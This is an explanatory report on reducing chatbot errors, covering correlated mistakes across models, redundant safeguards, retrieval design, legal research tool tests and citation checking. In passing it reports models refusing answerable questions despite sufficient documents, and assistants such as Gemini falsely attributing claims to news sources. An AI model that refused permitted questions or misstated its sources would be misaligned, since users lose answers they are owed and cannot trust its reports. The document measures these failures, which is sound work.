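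Proponents of N-version programming criticized the study, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. The study covered only one small program. Knight and Leveson said the method was less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, but that their result did not show it to be useless.

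Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding systems. The researchers gave the original specification to five systems running 23 models and asked for versions in three programming languages. Of the 69 combinations, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 entry tests. In the million-test run, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

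Redundancy still helped a good deal. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs and had each group vote. Average failures over the million tests fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, a threefold improvement. If the programs had failed independently, the average group would have failed less than once, an improvement of several hundredfold. The choice of programs also mattered, because more than two thirds of the groups never failed and the rest accounted for all the failures.

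Ghanem reports a similar result from Nogueira and colleagues, who worked with 224 programming problems and twelve models. A majority vote among five programs improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent.

### Language models share their mistakes

Programs are a special case because a test can establish exactly when they fail. For factual questions, the largest comparison is in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). The paper examines hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On the leaderboard with 71 models, where every question had three wrong options, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On the other, with 349 models and usually more options,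 they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

This agreement rate measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both fail, while the correlation $\varphi$ measures whether they tend to fail on the same questions. Identical wrong answers are especially harmful to any safeguard that compares models, because the match looks like confirmation.

Models from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture, shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for company and architecture. Buying the two best models from different companies therefore does less to ensure that their errors differ than a buyer might expect. One pair from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

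Kim and colleagues also had some models grade others, using the grader's own answers as the key. The graders overrated models less accurate than themselves because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they had made the same mistake. A checker that relies on its own memory will pass errors for the same reason. Comparing each claim with a supplied document gives a checker a better chance of catching these errors, provided that the document is right.

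More recent models still share errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a benchmark published in October, found that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the correct answer on 98.4% of questions, but voting did not always select it. The comparison slightly favors the single model, since nobody knew which one was best until the results were in. Still, a vote of 15 reasonably accurate models that erred independently would have easily beaten it.

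Combining different kinds of checker seems to help more than combining different models. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, found that two language-model checkers screening AI agents' actions missed the same problems far more often than a rule-based checker and a language-model checker did. For the carer's question, a simple program that compares every stated earnings limit with the official current figure may add more than a second model reading the whole answer, even though the program can check almost nothing else.

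### When another safeguard makes things worse

All these calculations assume that adding a safeguard leaves the others unchanged. The political scientist Scott Sagan challenged that assumption in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), an article about plans to post more guards at American nuclear sites after the attacks of September 11, 2001. He warned that extra protection can increase the risks it is meant to reduce.

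An added part can bring its own way of breaking everything else. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes Sagan's example of an aircraft on which 40% of engine failures also take out the other engines, for instance through fire. If each engine has a 10% chance of failing (a figure chosen here for easy arithmetic), an aircraft with $n$ engines loses all its power with probability

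$$1-0.96^n+0.06^n$$

That is 10% with one engine, 8.2% with two and 11.5% with three, so adding a second engine helps but adding a third does harm. Complexity can also do similar harm when there is no fire. Farnam Street describes an accident at the Fermi nuclear reactor in which a safety device broke off and blocked the flow of coolant.

In a chatbot, this objection applies most directly to safeguards that rewrite answers, like the correction step in the cardiology system mentioned earlier. A check that can only block answers cannot add a falsehood, but it can withhold a correct answer from someone who needs it.

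Sagan's other main worry was shirking, where people take less care because they believe someone else is also checking. Norman's *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004) cites NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed apparently because switches were installed upside down. More than 100 people had reviewed the spacecraft, and Norman suspects that having so many reviewers contributed to the crash, though one crash is not enough evidence for that.

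Shirking can cancel the benefit of an automatic check. For example, a reviewer might miss 10% of errors when working alone but 30% after hearing that software has already checked the answer. If the software misses half of all errors, and its misses are independent of the reviewer's, the two together miss 15%, which is more than the reviewer would miss alone.

In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) replied that Sagan had warned that more guards could make a site less secure but had not shown that they would. The outcome depends on how much guards shirk when they have colleagues, and there was no public data on that. In one of Sagan's models, a lone guard is 75% effective and each extra guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a force of six is worthless. Bunn changed the loss to 15% of each guard's current effectiveness, and the force became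 far more effective than it ever was in Sagan's version. With a loss of 5%, protection rose to nearly 100% and stayed there. Bunn also noted that extra colleagues can make guards more effective, because guards who expect to lose a fight may run away. Bunn recommended measuring performance in mock attacks.

A later simulation, Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires*, partly supported Sagan. It found that adding guards could make a force less secure if hostile guards infiltrated it, and that shirking made this worse, though shirking alone only wasted effort. Like Sagan's and Bunn's curves, the simulation calculates what follows from assumed effect strengths, so it cannot show how strong the effects really are.

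The objection is narrower for language models than for guards, because a program does not perform worse when another program runs after it. But the people around it can become careless. Reviewers may trust a green tick, and managers may stop maintaining the documents because they expect the checker to catch any errors. Bunn's answer applies to these people too, which means testing the reviewers with the software in place, since their miss rate without it may be quite different.

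### When one strong safeguard is better

The formula gives a threshold for choosing between one strong check and two weaker ones. If the strong check misses a share $s$ of errors and each weaker one misses $p$, the strong one lets fewer errors through when

$$s < p^2+\varphi\,p(1-p)$$

Two checks that each miss 10% of errors together miss 1% if their misses are independent, so they are better than a single check that misses 3%. The single check is better if the correlation between the pair's misses exceeds about 0.22. At a correlation of 0.4, the pair misses 4.6%, so any single check that misses less than that is better.

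Adding more weak checks does not help catch a type of error that all of them miss. If 5% of wrong answers omit a condition that no source checker looks for, five source checkers still miss at least 5% of errors. One adviser who misses 4% of each type of error would miss fewer than all five checkers combined.

False alarms can also affect whether stacking checks is worthwhile. Three checks that together hold back 14% of correct answers should be compared with a single check that is also allowed to hold back 14%. Most automatic checks have an adjustable threshold, and a stricter setting catches more errors but raises more false alarms. One good check at a stricter setting may provide much of the apparent benefit of stacking, with less to maintain.

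However, the strong safeguard has to work well on the service's own questions, and the operator has to know that it does before relying on it. A model that tops a leaderboard may still answer questions about pension deductions poorly. If nobody can tell which safeguard is best, using a few that work in different ways reduces the risk of relying on a weak one, even if one of them would have been enough.

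A single measure has the clearest advantage when it removes a cause of failure that the other safeguards share. For example, deleting the old leaflet with the £151 earnings limit from the index stops the model from quoting it to carers, adds no false alarms and takes a few minutes.

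## Grounding answers in retrieved documents

Most of the work of retrieval happens before anyone asks a question. The operator chooses a collection of documents, splits them into passages and builds a searchable index. When a question arrives, software searches the index and adds the best-matching passages to the model's input, with an instruction to answer from them. A mistake at any step can reach the user, and later steps rarely correct it.

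### Choosing and splitting the documents

A small collection that experts maintain is easier to keep correct than a large one, but it leaves more questions unanswered. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested three legal research tools that use retrieval. Ask Practical Law AI, which searched only articles by its owner's in-house lawyers, gave incomplete answers to 62% of the questions. The two tools that searched court decisions and statutes did so for 18% and 25%. But larger collections also contain more documents that are outdated or that apply somewhere else.

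Labels for date, place and legal status let the search exclude such documents, as long as someone keeps the labels correct. The search has to exclude them before the model reads the text. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, another of the three tools, sometimes repeated statements from overruled cases without citing the cases. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software added citations after the model had written its answer and left out any overruled case. If so, the claims most likely to be false had no source for the reader to check.

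Passages commonly run from 200 to 512 tokens, as Kartal, Kose and colleagues (2025) describe in *RAGSmith*. Short passages contain little irrelevant text but can separate a rule from its exceptions. Long passages are more likely to contain the whole answer, but also text that may distract the model. Many systems overlap neighbouring passages, which keeps a sentence at the boundary intact but doesn't bring together a rule and an exception that are pages apart.

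Another remedy is to attach the missing context to each passage. STARA, a research tool for US statutes, keeps the structure of the law when it splits the text and adds the relevant definitions, cross-references and parent provisions. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) tested it on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance, and it got 83% right, well ahead of a standard retrieval system. The two systems differ in other ways, so better splitting may explain only part of the gain.

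### Finding the right passages

Semantic search looks for passages that resemble the question in meaning. As in the first RAG system, a network (the embedding model) turns the question and every passage into lists of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get lists, or vectors, that point in similar directions, so the software can rank each passage $d$ against the question $q$ by cosine similarity:

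$$\cos(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. The bottom divides by the vectors' lengths, so only their directions affect the score. Two vectors that point the same way score 1, and two at right angles score 0.

Suppose each vector had only three numbers, for earnings, pensions and disability benefits. (The numbers in real vectors have no such readable meanings.) The carer's question about earnings and a pension contribution might become (2, 1, 0).

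| Passage | Vector | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Old leaflet: £151 limit, with a note on pensions | (3, 1, 0) | 0.99 |
| Current guidance: £204 limit | (3, 0, 1) | 0.85 |
| Current guidance: deduction for pension contributions | (1, 3, 0) | 0.71 |
| Current guidance: the mother's qualifying benefit | (1, 0, 3) | 0.28 |

For the old leaflet, the top of the fraction is 2×3 + 1×1 + 0×0 = 7 and the bottom is √5 × √10, which gives 0.99. The leaflet ranks first because the formula doesn't measure a document's age. The condition about the mother ranks last because the question doesn't mention her benefits, and a carer who doesn't know about a condition is unlikely to ask about it. If the service passes on only the top two passages, the model receives two conflicting limits and no sign that the condition exists. Passing on more passages would include the condition but also add more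 irrelevant text.

Keyword search ranks passages by the words they share with the question. BM25, the usual method, gives rare words more weight. Keyword search finds exact names and section numbers well, but it can miss guidance on earnings "after tax" when the user writes "take-home pay". Semantic search handles paraphrase but can return passages about a different idea that sounds similar. When Magesh and colleagues asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, Lexis+ AI relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated legal term.

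Keyword search also has an advantage when the collection doesn't contain the answer, because it can return nothing, whereas semantic search can always return the nearest passage. *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026) removed the supporting passages for 400 questions in each of three datasets. A model that wrote its own keyword queries refused to answer 82.8% of these questions and gave wrong, unsupported answers to 8.3%. With a mixture of keyword and semantic search, it refused 76.7% and gave such answers to 12.8%.

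The better search method can depend on the model that uses the results. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) tested BM25 and a semantic search method with four models on 317 questions about EU data protection law and Luxembourg's civil code. They counted the answers that contained at least one unsupported claim.

| Model | Law | Keyword search | Semantic search |
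|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Data protection | 20.1% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5 | Civil code | 8.3% | 22.0% |
| GPT-4 | Data protection | 30.9% | 20.1% |
| GPT-4 | Civil code | 15.5% | 9.5% |

An operator who had chosen semantic search for GPT-4 would have been wise to retest before switching to GPT-5. The exact figures deserve some caution because some of the paper's stricter rates, which count only contradicted claims, are higher than the broader rates that should include those claims.

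Many services run both searches and merge the results. Kartal and colleagues report that such hybrids often do better than either method alone, especially in mixed collections. A re-ranker, a second model that processes the question and one passage together and scores the pair, can then sort the best 20 to 100 candidates. It is more accurate than comparing two vectors, but it is too slow for a whole collection and can't recover passages that the initial searches missed.

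Software can also rewrite the question before searching, which helps with follow-ups such as "And if I earn more?" In one variant, the model writes a hypothetical answer and the software looks for passages that resemble it. This works well for short, vague questions. But if the model includes £151 in that answer, the search may well rank the old leaflet higher.

This tuning may bring only modest gains. Kartal and colleagues ran an automated search over 46,080 possible pipelines, testing candidates on 100 questions in each of six subjects. The pipelines it found beat a basic one by 3.8% on average, on a score that combines retrieval quality and answer quality. The documents were Wikipedia articles, so the experiment didn't cover collections with several editions of the same leaflet. For a benefits service, removing old editions probably helps more than finding the ideal re-ranker.

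### Telling the model to use what the search found

Developers usually instruct the model to answer only from the supplied passages and to say so if they don't contain the answer. A strict instruction discourages unsupported additions but can also make the model decline questions it could have answered. A looser one lets the model fill gaps with what it learned in training.

Models often fail to follow an instruction to abstain when the retrieved documents lack the answer. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) tested 12 models that were told to reply "unanswerable" in such cases. The models still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of 300 questions with insufficient documents. They also refused to answer up to 29.7% of another 300 questions with sufficient documents. The largest model tested had 32 billion parameters, so these results may not hold for the biggest commercial models. *LIT-RAGBench*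 (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4 was notably good at abstaining, but that many models invented plausible details when the evidence was missing and some abstained when it was present.

Magesh and colleagues warn that a model may rely on what it learned in training instead of the retrieved passage when a special rule conflicts with a general one, because the training text may contain far more about the general rule. A new earnings limit is at a similar disadvantage because the old figures have had more time to appear in training text.

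Passages can also be ambiguous. A model can't tell which year "The limit is £196 a week" applies to if the year was in a heading that the splitting removed. *SoK* (2026), a survey of systems in which a model searches repeatedly, points out that a false claim from an early step can become the basis of the next search. A model that relies on its passages may also repeat a falsehood that someone has planted in them.

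### When the passages do not contain the answer

A passage can be on the right subject and still not answer the question. To tell these cases apart, *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a test that needs only the question $Q$ and the supplied passages, or context, $C$. The context is sufficient if and only if some $A'$ is a plausible answer to $Q$ given the information in $C$. Because $A'$ does not have to be true, an old leaflet that gives the wrong limit is still sufficient context, and a filter that checks only for sufficiency will let it through.

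The researchers used three public question sets: 452 questions from FreshQA, whose answers can change over time, and 500 each from Musique and HotPotQA, many of which require combining several facts. Gemini 1.5 Pro labelled each context as sufficient or insufficient, and was right 93% of the time when checked against 115 human labels. Only 77.4% of FreshQA questions had sufficient context, even though people had picked the sources by hand, and the figure for Musique was 44.6%.

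Retrieval produced more correct answers overall but fewer abstentions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them. GPT-4o's abstention rate fell from 34.4% to 31.2%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from 100% to 18.6%. Retrieval is partly meant to reduce abstentions, by giving models information they lack. Gemini's 100% matches its result on FreshQA, and if the 18.6% is also from FreshQA, most of those questions came with enough information to answer them.

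The harm is clearer in the 115 questions that people labelled, which the researchers chose to be difficult. The context was sufficient for 63 and insufficient for 52.

| Model | Wrong, sufficient context | Wrong, insufficient context | Abstained, insufficient context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 40.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 15.4% | 61.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 36.5% | 53.8% |

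These figures allow a rough estimate of what better search would achieve. If a share $s$ of questions gets sufficient context, and the model answers wrongly at rate $e_1$ with it and $e_2$ without it, the overall rate of wrong answers is

$$s\,e_1+(1-s)\,e_2$$

Raising $s$ from 55% to 90% would cut Claude's rate from about 18% to 6.5%, and Gemini's from 26% to 17%. GPT-4o's would fall only from 14% to 13%, although it would answer many more questions correctly instead of abstaining. These estimates assume that the two error rates stay the same as search improves, and each error rate is based on only a few dozen questions. Even so, an operator should measure both rates before paying for a better search engine, because better search won't help much if the model misreads good passages.

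Irrelevant text seems to do less damage when the retrieved passages also contain the answer. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), a study of small models, replaced two of five useful passages with similar-looking ones that lacked the answer. Among the questions the models answered, the share of exact matches fell only from 56.9% to 54.9%.

Blocking every answer with insufficient context would also block many correct ones. On the three public sets, the stronger models got 35% to 62% of such questions right through their training, partial clues or luck. Joren and colleagues instead combined the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence and made the system abstain below an adjustable threshold. For Gemini, GPT and Gemma, a smaller Google model, this raised accuracy on the questions they answered by 2% to 10%, though the label added nothing in one pairing of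 model and dataset.

Training a small model to abstain worked badly. Researchers replaced a fifth of the answers in Mistral 7B's training examples with "I don't know". On Musique, the model's abstention rate then fell from 11.8% to about 2% or less, and its rate of wrong answers rose from 59.4% to about 75%.

The models in these experiments date from 2024. Google's current model, Gemini 4, rarely gives wrong answers on the AA-Omniscience test described earlier. But models take that test without documents, so it can't show whether irrelevant passages still lead a model to answer when it should abstain.

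### Legal research tools sold as reliable

Law is a hard test for retrieval because the right source depends on the court, the place and the date. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, and an executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, claimed that retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". Magesh and colleagues tested such claims with 202 questions, which they registered before testing so that they could not pick questions that made the tools look bad. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exams, and 70 concerned particular jurisdictions or recent changes in the law. Thirty asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise.

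Graders with legal expertise scored every response by hand. A response counted as hallucinated if it contained false information or cited a source that did not support a key claim. A response was incomplete if it failed to answer or gave no source for its key claims, and accurate if it was correct and properly sourced. Another grader independently rescored 48 responses and agreed with the original label on 85.4% of them.

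| Tool (spring 2024) | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | 17% |

*What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (LLRX, 2026) reports that GPT-4 without retrieval hallucinated on 43% of the same questions. Westlaw's tool is the closest comparison because it appears to run on GPT-4. Retrieval and Westlaw's other engineering together may have cut the rate by about a quarter. This estimate is uncertain because the researchers told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which may have discouraged it from abstaining.

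Ask Practical Law AI had the same hallucination rate as Lexis+ AI only because it so often failed to give a complete answer. Nearly half of its complete answers contained hallucinations, compared with about a fifth of Lexis+ AI's.

The tools also failed for different reasons. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinated answers from Lexis+ AI but only 20% of those from Westlaw. Reasoning errors contributed to 28% for Lexis+ AI and 61% for Westlaw. For instance, Westlaw's tool stated that a court had recognised users' property rights in a video game, when the passage was describing the defendant's own announcement. Because the tools are closed, the researchers had to infer these causes from the answers and the lists of retrieved documents.

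The questions were deliberately difficult, so the rates don't estimate how often lawyers encountered errors in everyday use, but they are enough to refute the claim that retrieval had solved the problem.

### A retrieval tool against a reasoning model

A lawyer can correct a tool's mistakes, so the quality of finished work matters as well as the quality of raw answers. Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, studied finished work in a randomised trial with law students and tools from 2024. In the design described by Michigan Law (2025), 127 students each completed six tasks, such as drafting a contract or analysing a complaint. They did two without AI, two with Vincent AI, a legal tool that uses retrieval, and two with o1-preview, an OpenAI model that works through a problem before answering. The researchers randomised which tool each student used for which task.

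The reasoning model and Vincent AI both improved the quality of the students' work, and they raised productivity in five of the six tasks, with significant gains of 50% to 130%. The reasoning model deepened the students' analysis but introduced hallucinations. Work done with Vincent AI had roughly the same hallucination rate as work done without AI, according to LLRX.

This is good evidence that people using a retrieval tool can work much faster without making more errors of this kind. It is weaker evidence about the effect of retrieval itself, because the two products differed in other ways and the students could drop or correct whatever looked wrong. Schwarcz and colleagues suggest combining retrieval with reasoning, since each seemed to supply what the other lacked.

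### Later tests of legal tools

Vals AI's *VLAIR* (October 2025) is more favourable to the industry. Lawyers and law librarians graded answers to 200 research questions without knowing which product had written them. When they gave an answer, three legal tools were accurate 78% to 81% of the time, and ChatGPT with web search scored 80%. The legal tools scored an average of 6 points higher than ChatGPT on the quality of their sources, except on questions that needed the latest information. On an overall measure of accuracy, sources and presentation, the AI products scored 74% to 78%, and a group of lawyers working without AI scored 69%.

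Those results may overstate the field's performance, because vendors could withdraw their products before publication and neither Westlaw nor Lexis appears among the four. Scores fell by 14 points on average when a question involved more than one jurisdiction.

Afane and colleagues tested the Westlaw and Lexis features that compare the laws of all fifty states. On the unemployment insurance questions, Westlaw AI was right 58% of the time and Lexis+ AI 64%. Answering "yes" to everything would have scored 50%. The tools erred in opposite directions, with half of Westlaw's "yes" answers wrong and Lexis finding only 29% of the provisions listed in the answer key.

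The comparison isn't entirely fair to the commercial tools. Westlaw's 300-character limit meant the researchers had to cut the background they gave with each question, and some of the researchers had helped develop STARA. They also found gaps in the answer key, which US government lawyers had compiled over several months. Correcting the key raised STARA's score from 83% to 92%, but the researchers applied the corrections only to STARA, so its 92% isn't directly comparable with the other tools' uncorrected scores.

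The study by Das and colleagues covers newer models, though not commercial products. Between 8% and 48% of answers contained an unsupported claim, depending on the system and the body of law, and a further 142 questions from legal experts produced similar results. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) observes that studies of legal AI appear slowly while the field changes fast, and that each tests particular tools on particular tasks at one point in time. The available results therefore can't show how much the tools have improved since 2024.

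Users still get into trouble with legal AI tools. In October 2026, a US federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them, according to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026). The paper cites a public tracker with 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. These counts don't give an error rate, because they also rise as more people use AI and more courts look for mistakes. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) describes a subtler defect than invented authorities in recent filings, where the source is real but does not support the claim.

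## Tying each claim to a source and checking that the source supports it

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, distinguishes three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's situation. A list of links often shows only that the sources exist, and sometimes it doesn't show even that. Whether the sources support the answer is harder to establish, and it depends partly on when the system adds the citations.

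### Three ways to produce an answer with citations

The simplest design has the model cite while it writes. Software numbers the retrieved passages, and the prompt instructs the model to put a passage's number after each claim it takes from that passage. This adds little computation, because each marker is only a few tokens long. But the model predicts markers as it predicts any other token, so a marker can be wrong. The model may copy the £204 earnings limit from one passage and cite another, or add a sentence from memory and cite whichever passage is closest in subject. *C$^2$-Cite* (2026) notes that prompting for citations depends on how precisely the model follows the prompt's format, and instead trains a model to connect each marker more closely with the content it refers to.

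In a more careful design, a model first marks the sentences in the retrieved passages that bear on the question, then writes from those sentences alone. Slobodkin and colleagues called this "attribute first, then generate" in 2024. Each sentence of the answer can then point to a line or two, which a reader can check faster than a whole page. The selection adds at least one step before the user sees any text, and anything it leaves out is lost. If it drops the rule that the carer's mother must receive a qualifying benefit, the answer will probably omit the rule too. *GenerationPrograms* (2025) tracks sources even more closely by having the model produce a small program of text operations on them. The program's trace shows which sources went into each part of the answer.

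The model can also write the whole answer first, and software can then search for a source for each sentence. This works with any model and can expose sentences that have no source, but it requires a search and a comparison for every sentence. It can also attach reputable sources to a wrong answer. If the model writes £151 from memory, the search will find the old leaflet with the same figure. Some methods examine the model's internal signals instead of searching, which requires access to those signals.

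In the survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), 58% of approaches to attribution with outside evidence retrieve documents before the model writes, and 18% look for evidence afterwards.

*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compares citing while writing with adding citations afterwards, using four datasets that each have a reference list of correct citations. Its "coverage" score is the share of those citations that appear in the answer, and its "correctness" score averages precision and recall against the same list.

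| Dataset | Coverage, citing while writing | Coverage, citing afterwards | Correctness, citing while writing | Correctness, citing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE (general questions) | 37% | 75% | 21% | 42% |
| LongBench-Cite (long documents) | 65% | 78% | 12% | 12% |
| REASONS (scientific papers) | 97% | 99% | 27% | 26% |
| FEVER (fact verification) | 27% | 74% | 94% | 75% |

Two library experts also judged samples of the answers. All claims had adequate support in 78% of answers with citations added afterwards and in 69% of those with citations added during writing. Saxena and colleagues therefore recommend adding citations afterwards for high-stakes uses and during writing where precision matters most.

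The evidence for that advice is thin. Nearly all the methods ran on a model with 8 billion parameters, which is far weaker than current commercial models. The FEVER result is also puzzling, because a correctness of 94% requires a recall of at least 89%, yet the paper reports a coverage of only 27% and defines coverage and recall in almost the same way. Retrieval made a bigger difference than timing. On FEVER, it raised the correctness of citing while writing from 27% to 77%.

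The sources also differ on the efficiency of citing while writing. *C$^2$-Cite* describes it as the efficient option, whereas Saxena and colleagues found that the advanced form of this approach was much slower. That form adds retrieval, step-by-step reasoning and a check for missing citations, and these extra steps probably explain the difference. An operator can compare the two designs fairly by timing both on the service's own questions.

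### Scoring the citations

A sentence is "attributable to identified sources" if a reader could accurately put "according to this source" in front of it, even if the source is wrong. Rashkin and colleagues developed this standard for text written by language models. It applies to the sentence as a reader would understand it in context, so "It is £204" passes only if the context makes clear what "it" is.

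Two measures apply the standard to a whole answer:

$$\text{citation recall}=\frac{\text{sentences that their citations fully support}}{\text{all sentences}}$$

$$\text{citation precision}=\frac{\text{citations that help support their sentence}}{\text{all citations}}$$

Suppose a chatbot gives the carer this answer:

| Sentence | Cited source | Supporting citations | Fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|
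| You can earn up to £204 a week after tax, National Insurance and expenses. | Official guidance | 1 of 1 | yes |
| Half of your pension contribution also comes off. | Carers UK | 1 of 1 | yes |
| Your earnings count as £198, so you are within the limit. | Both of the above | 2 of 2 | yes |
| Carer's Allowance is £86.45 a week. | List of benefit rates | 1 of 1 | yes |
| Your first payment will arrive within two weeks. | List of benefit rates | 0 of 1 | no |

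Four of the five sentences have full support, so recall is 80%. Five of the six citations help support their sentence, so precision is 83%. The third sentence needs both of its sources, because one gives the limit and the other the deduction. A checker that tested each source separately would reject both citations, and recall would fall to 60% and precision to 50%.

Removing the citation from the last sentence would raise precision to 100% without improving the answer. Removing the whole sentence would bring both scores to 100%, but the answer would still omit the condition about the mother's benefit.

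Both measures also give trivial and decisive claims equal weight. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about how long a character in *The Choice* was in a coma. The answer had five citations, all attached to the words "novel" and "the choice", and none for "three months", the fact the user had asked for. A service can guard against this by listing the decisive claims for each kind of answer and scoring their citations separately.

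### Checking support automatically

Automatic checking usually starts by splitting the answer into separate claims, because one sentence can contain both a supported claim and an unsupported one. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* argues for splitting long medical answers this way, then validating each claim, tracing it to its source and correcting it if necessary. But splitting can change a claim's meaning by removing context. For example, "You can claim if your mother gets Attendance Allowance" may become "You can claim". Any claim the splitter drops will go unchecked.

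The next step tests whether a passage entails the claim, meaning that anyone who accepts the passage must also accept the claim. A classifier trained on pairs of texts estimates the probability of this. When the answer doesn't specify a passage, software can compare the claim $c$ with every retrieved passage $d_j$ and accept it if

$$\max_j \; p_{\text{entail}}(d_j, c) > \tau$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold that the operator sets. Under this rule one agreeing passage is enough, even if all the others contradict the claim, so the old leaflet alone would get the £151 limit accepted. Checking passages one at a time also causes false alarms for claims that need two of them, like the £198 calculation. And some classifiers may confuse silence with denial. A chatbot made that mistake about the Georgian broadcaster GPB: it found nothing in GPB's coverage about Elon Musk giving a Nazi salute, and concluded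 that according to GPB he had not given one. The coverage neither supported nor contradicted the claim.

A language model can act as the judge instead. It can read several passages together, follow simple arithmetic and explain its verdict, but it costs more per claim. It may also approve a statement that the passage doesn't contain, because it learned that statement, true or false, in training. Such mistakes are easier to find if the judge is told to quote the supporting words and another program checks that the quote appears in the passage.

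An operator who has measured the judge's error rates on a hand-checked sample can correct its totals. If the judge misses a share $m$ of unsupported claims and wrongly flags a share $f$ of supported ones, and it flags a share $o$ of all claims, the true share of unsupported claims is

$$u=\frac{o-f}{1-m-f}$$

Suppose a judge misses 15% of unsupported claims and wrongly flags 5% of supported ones. If it flags 8% of all claims, then less than 4% are actually unsupported, and more than half of its flags are false alarms.

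Exact matching is the check that needs the least computing. A program extracts every name, number and quotation from the answer and looks for it in the cited passage. It always catches a changed digit if the correct figure is the only one in the passage. It also catches altered quotations. The chatbot Perplexity, for example, changed a union leader's "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions" but kept the quotation marks. However, the program doesn't check what a number refers to. The false claim "Carer's Allowance is £204 a week" passes because the guidance gives £204 as the earnings limit. A genuine quotation attributed to the wrong person may also pass if the passage names both people. A correctly calculated figure, such as £198, causes a false alarm because it appears in no source.

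### Medical answers

SourceCheckup, published in 2025, tests whether the references that language models give for medical statements support those statements. Its creators write in Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* that they built it because references let doctors and patients verify an answer, but there was very little evidence on how well models could substantiate their claims. According to *When fluency outpaces provenance*, SourceCheckup found that valid links did not guarantee fully supported answers, even from models that used retrieval. A medical service therefore can't rely on a link checker alone.

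*Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, a later study, examined the simpler question of whether references are accurate. It used clinical guidelines from the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons and compared the details of each citation with the record in PubMed, a database of medical research. Only 49.34% of the citations were correct in every detail. The study calls this an upper bound on reliability, because a perfectly formatted reference may still be irrelevant or fail to support the claim. But it also counted small typos as failures, and a reader could probably still find the right paper. A single medical student graded each response, with no second grader.

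### News answers in fourteen languages

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC led the study *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries graded answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to 30 common questions about the news, such as "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" The questions came from what audiences ask and were not chosen for difficulty. The broadcasters generated the answers in May and June 2025 with the free versions of the assistants, after lifting any technical blocks on their own content.

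The journalists rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and any views wrongly attributed to their organisation. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. Significant sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, followed by problems with accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%. Sourcing problems included sources that didn't support the claim, false statements about where information came from, and answers with no sources at all.

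| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Gemini accounts for more than half of the sourcing problems, and the rate for the other three assistants is about 18%. Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers, and 54% contained false or unverifiable statements about sources, such as "according to CBC News" above a list of links that didn't include CBC. The EBU thinks its wording may have contributed, because each broadcaster began its questions by asking the assistant to use that broadcaster's sources where possible. Gemini may have responded by naming the broadcaster without using its reports. Ordinary users rarely phrase questions that way, so Gemini's rate could have been lower in everyday use.

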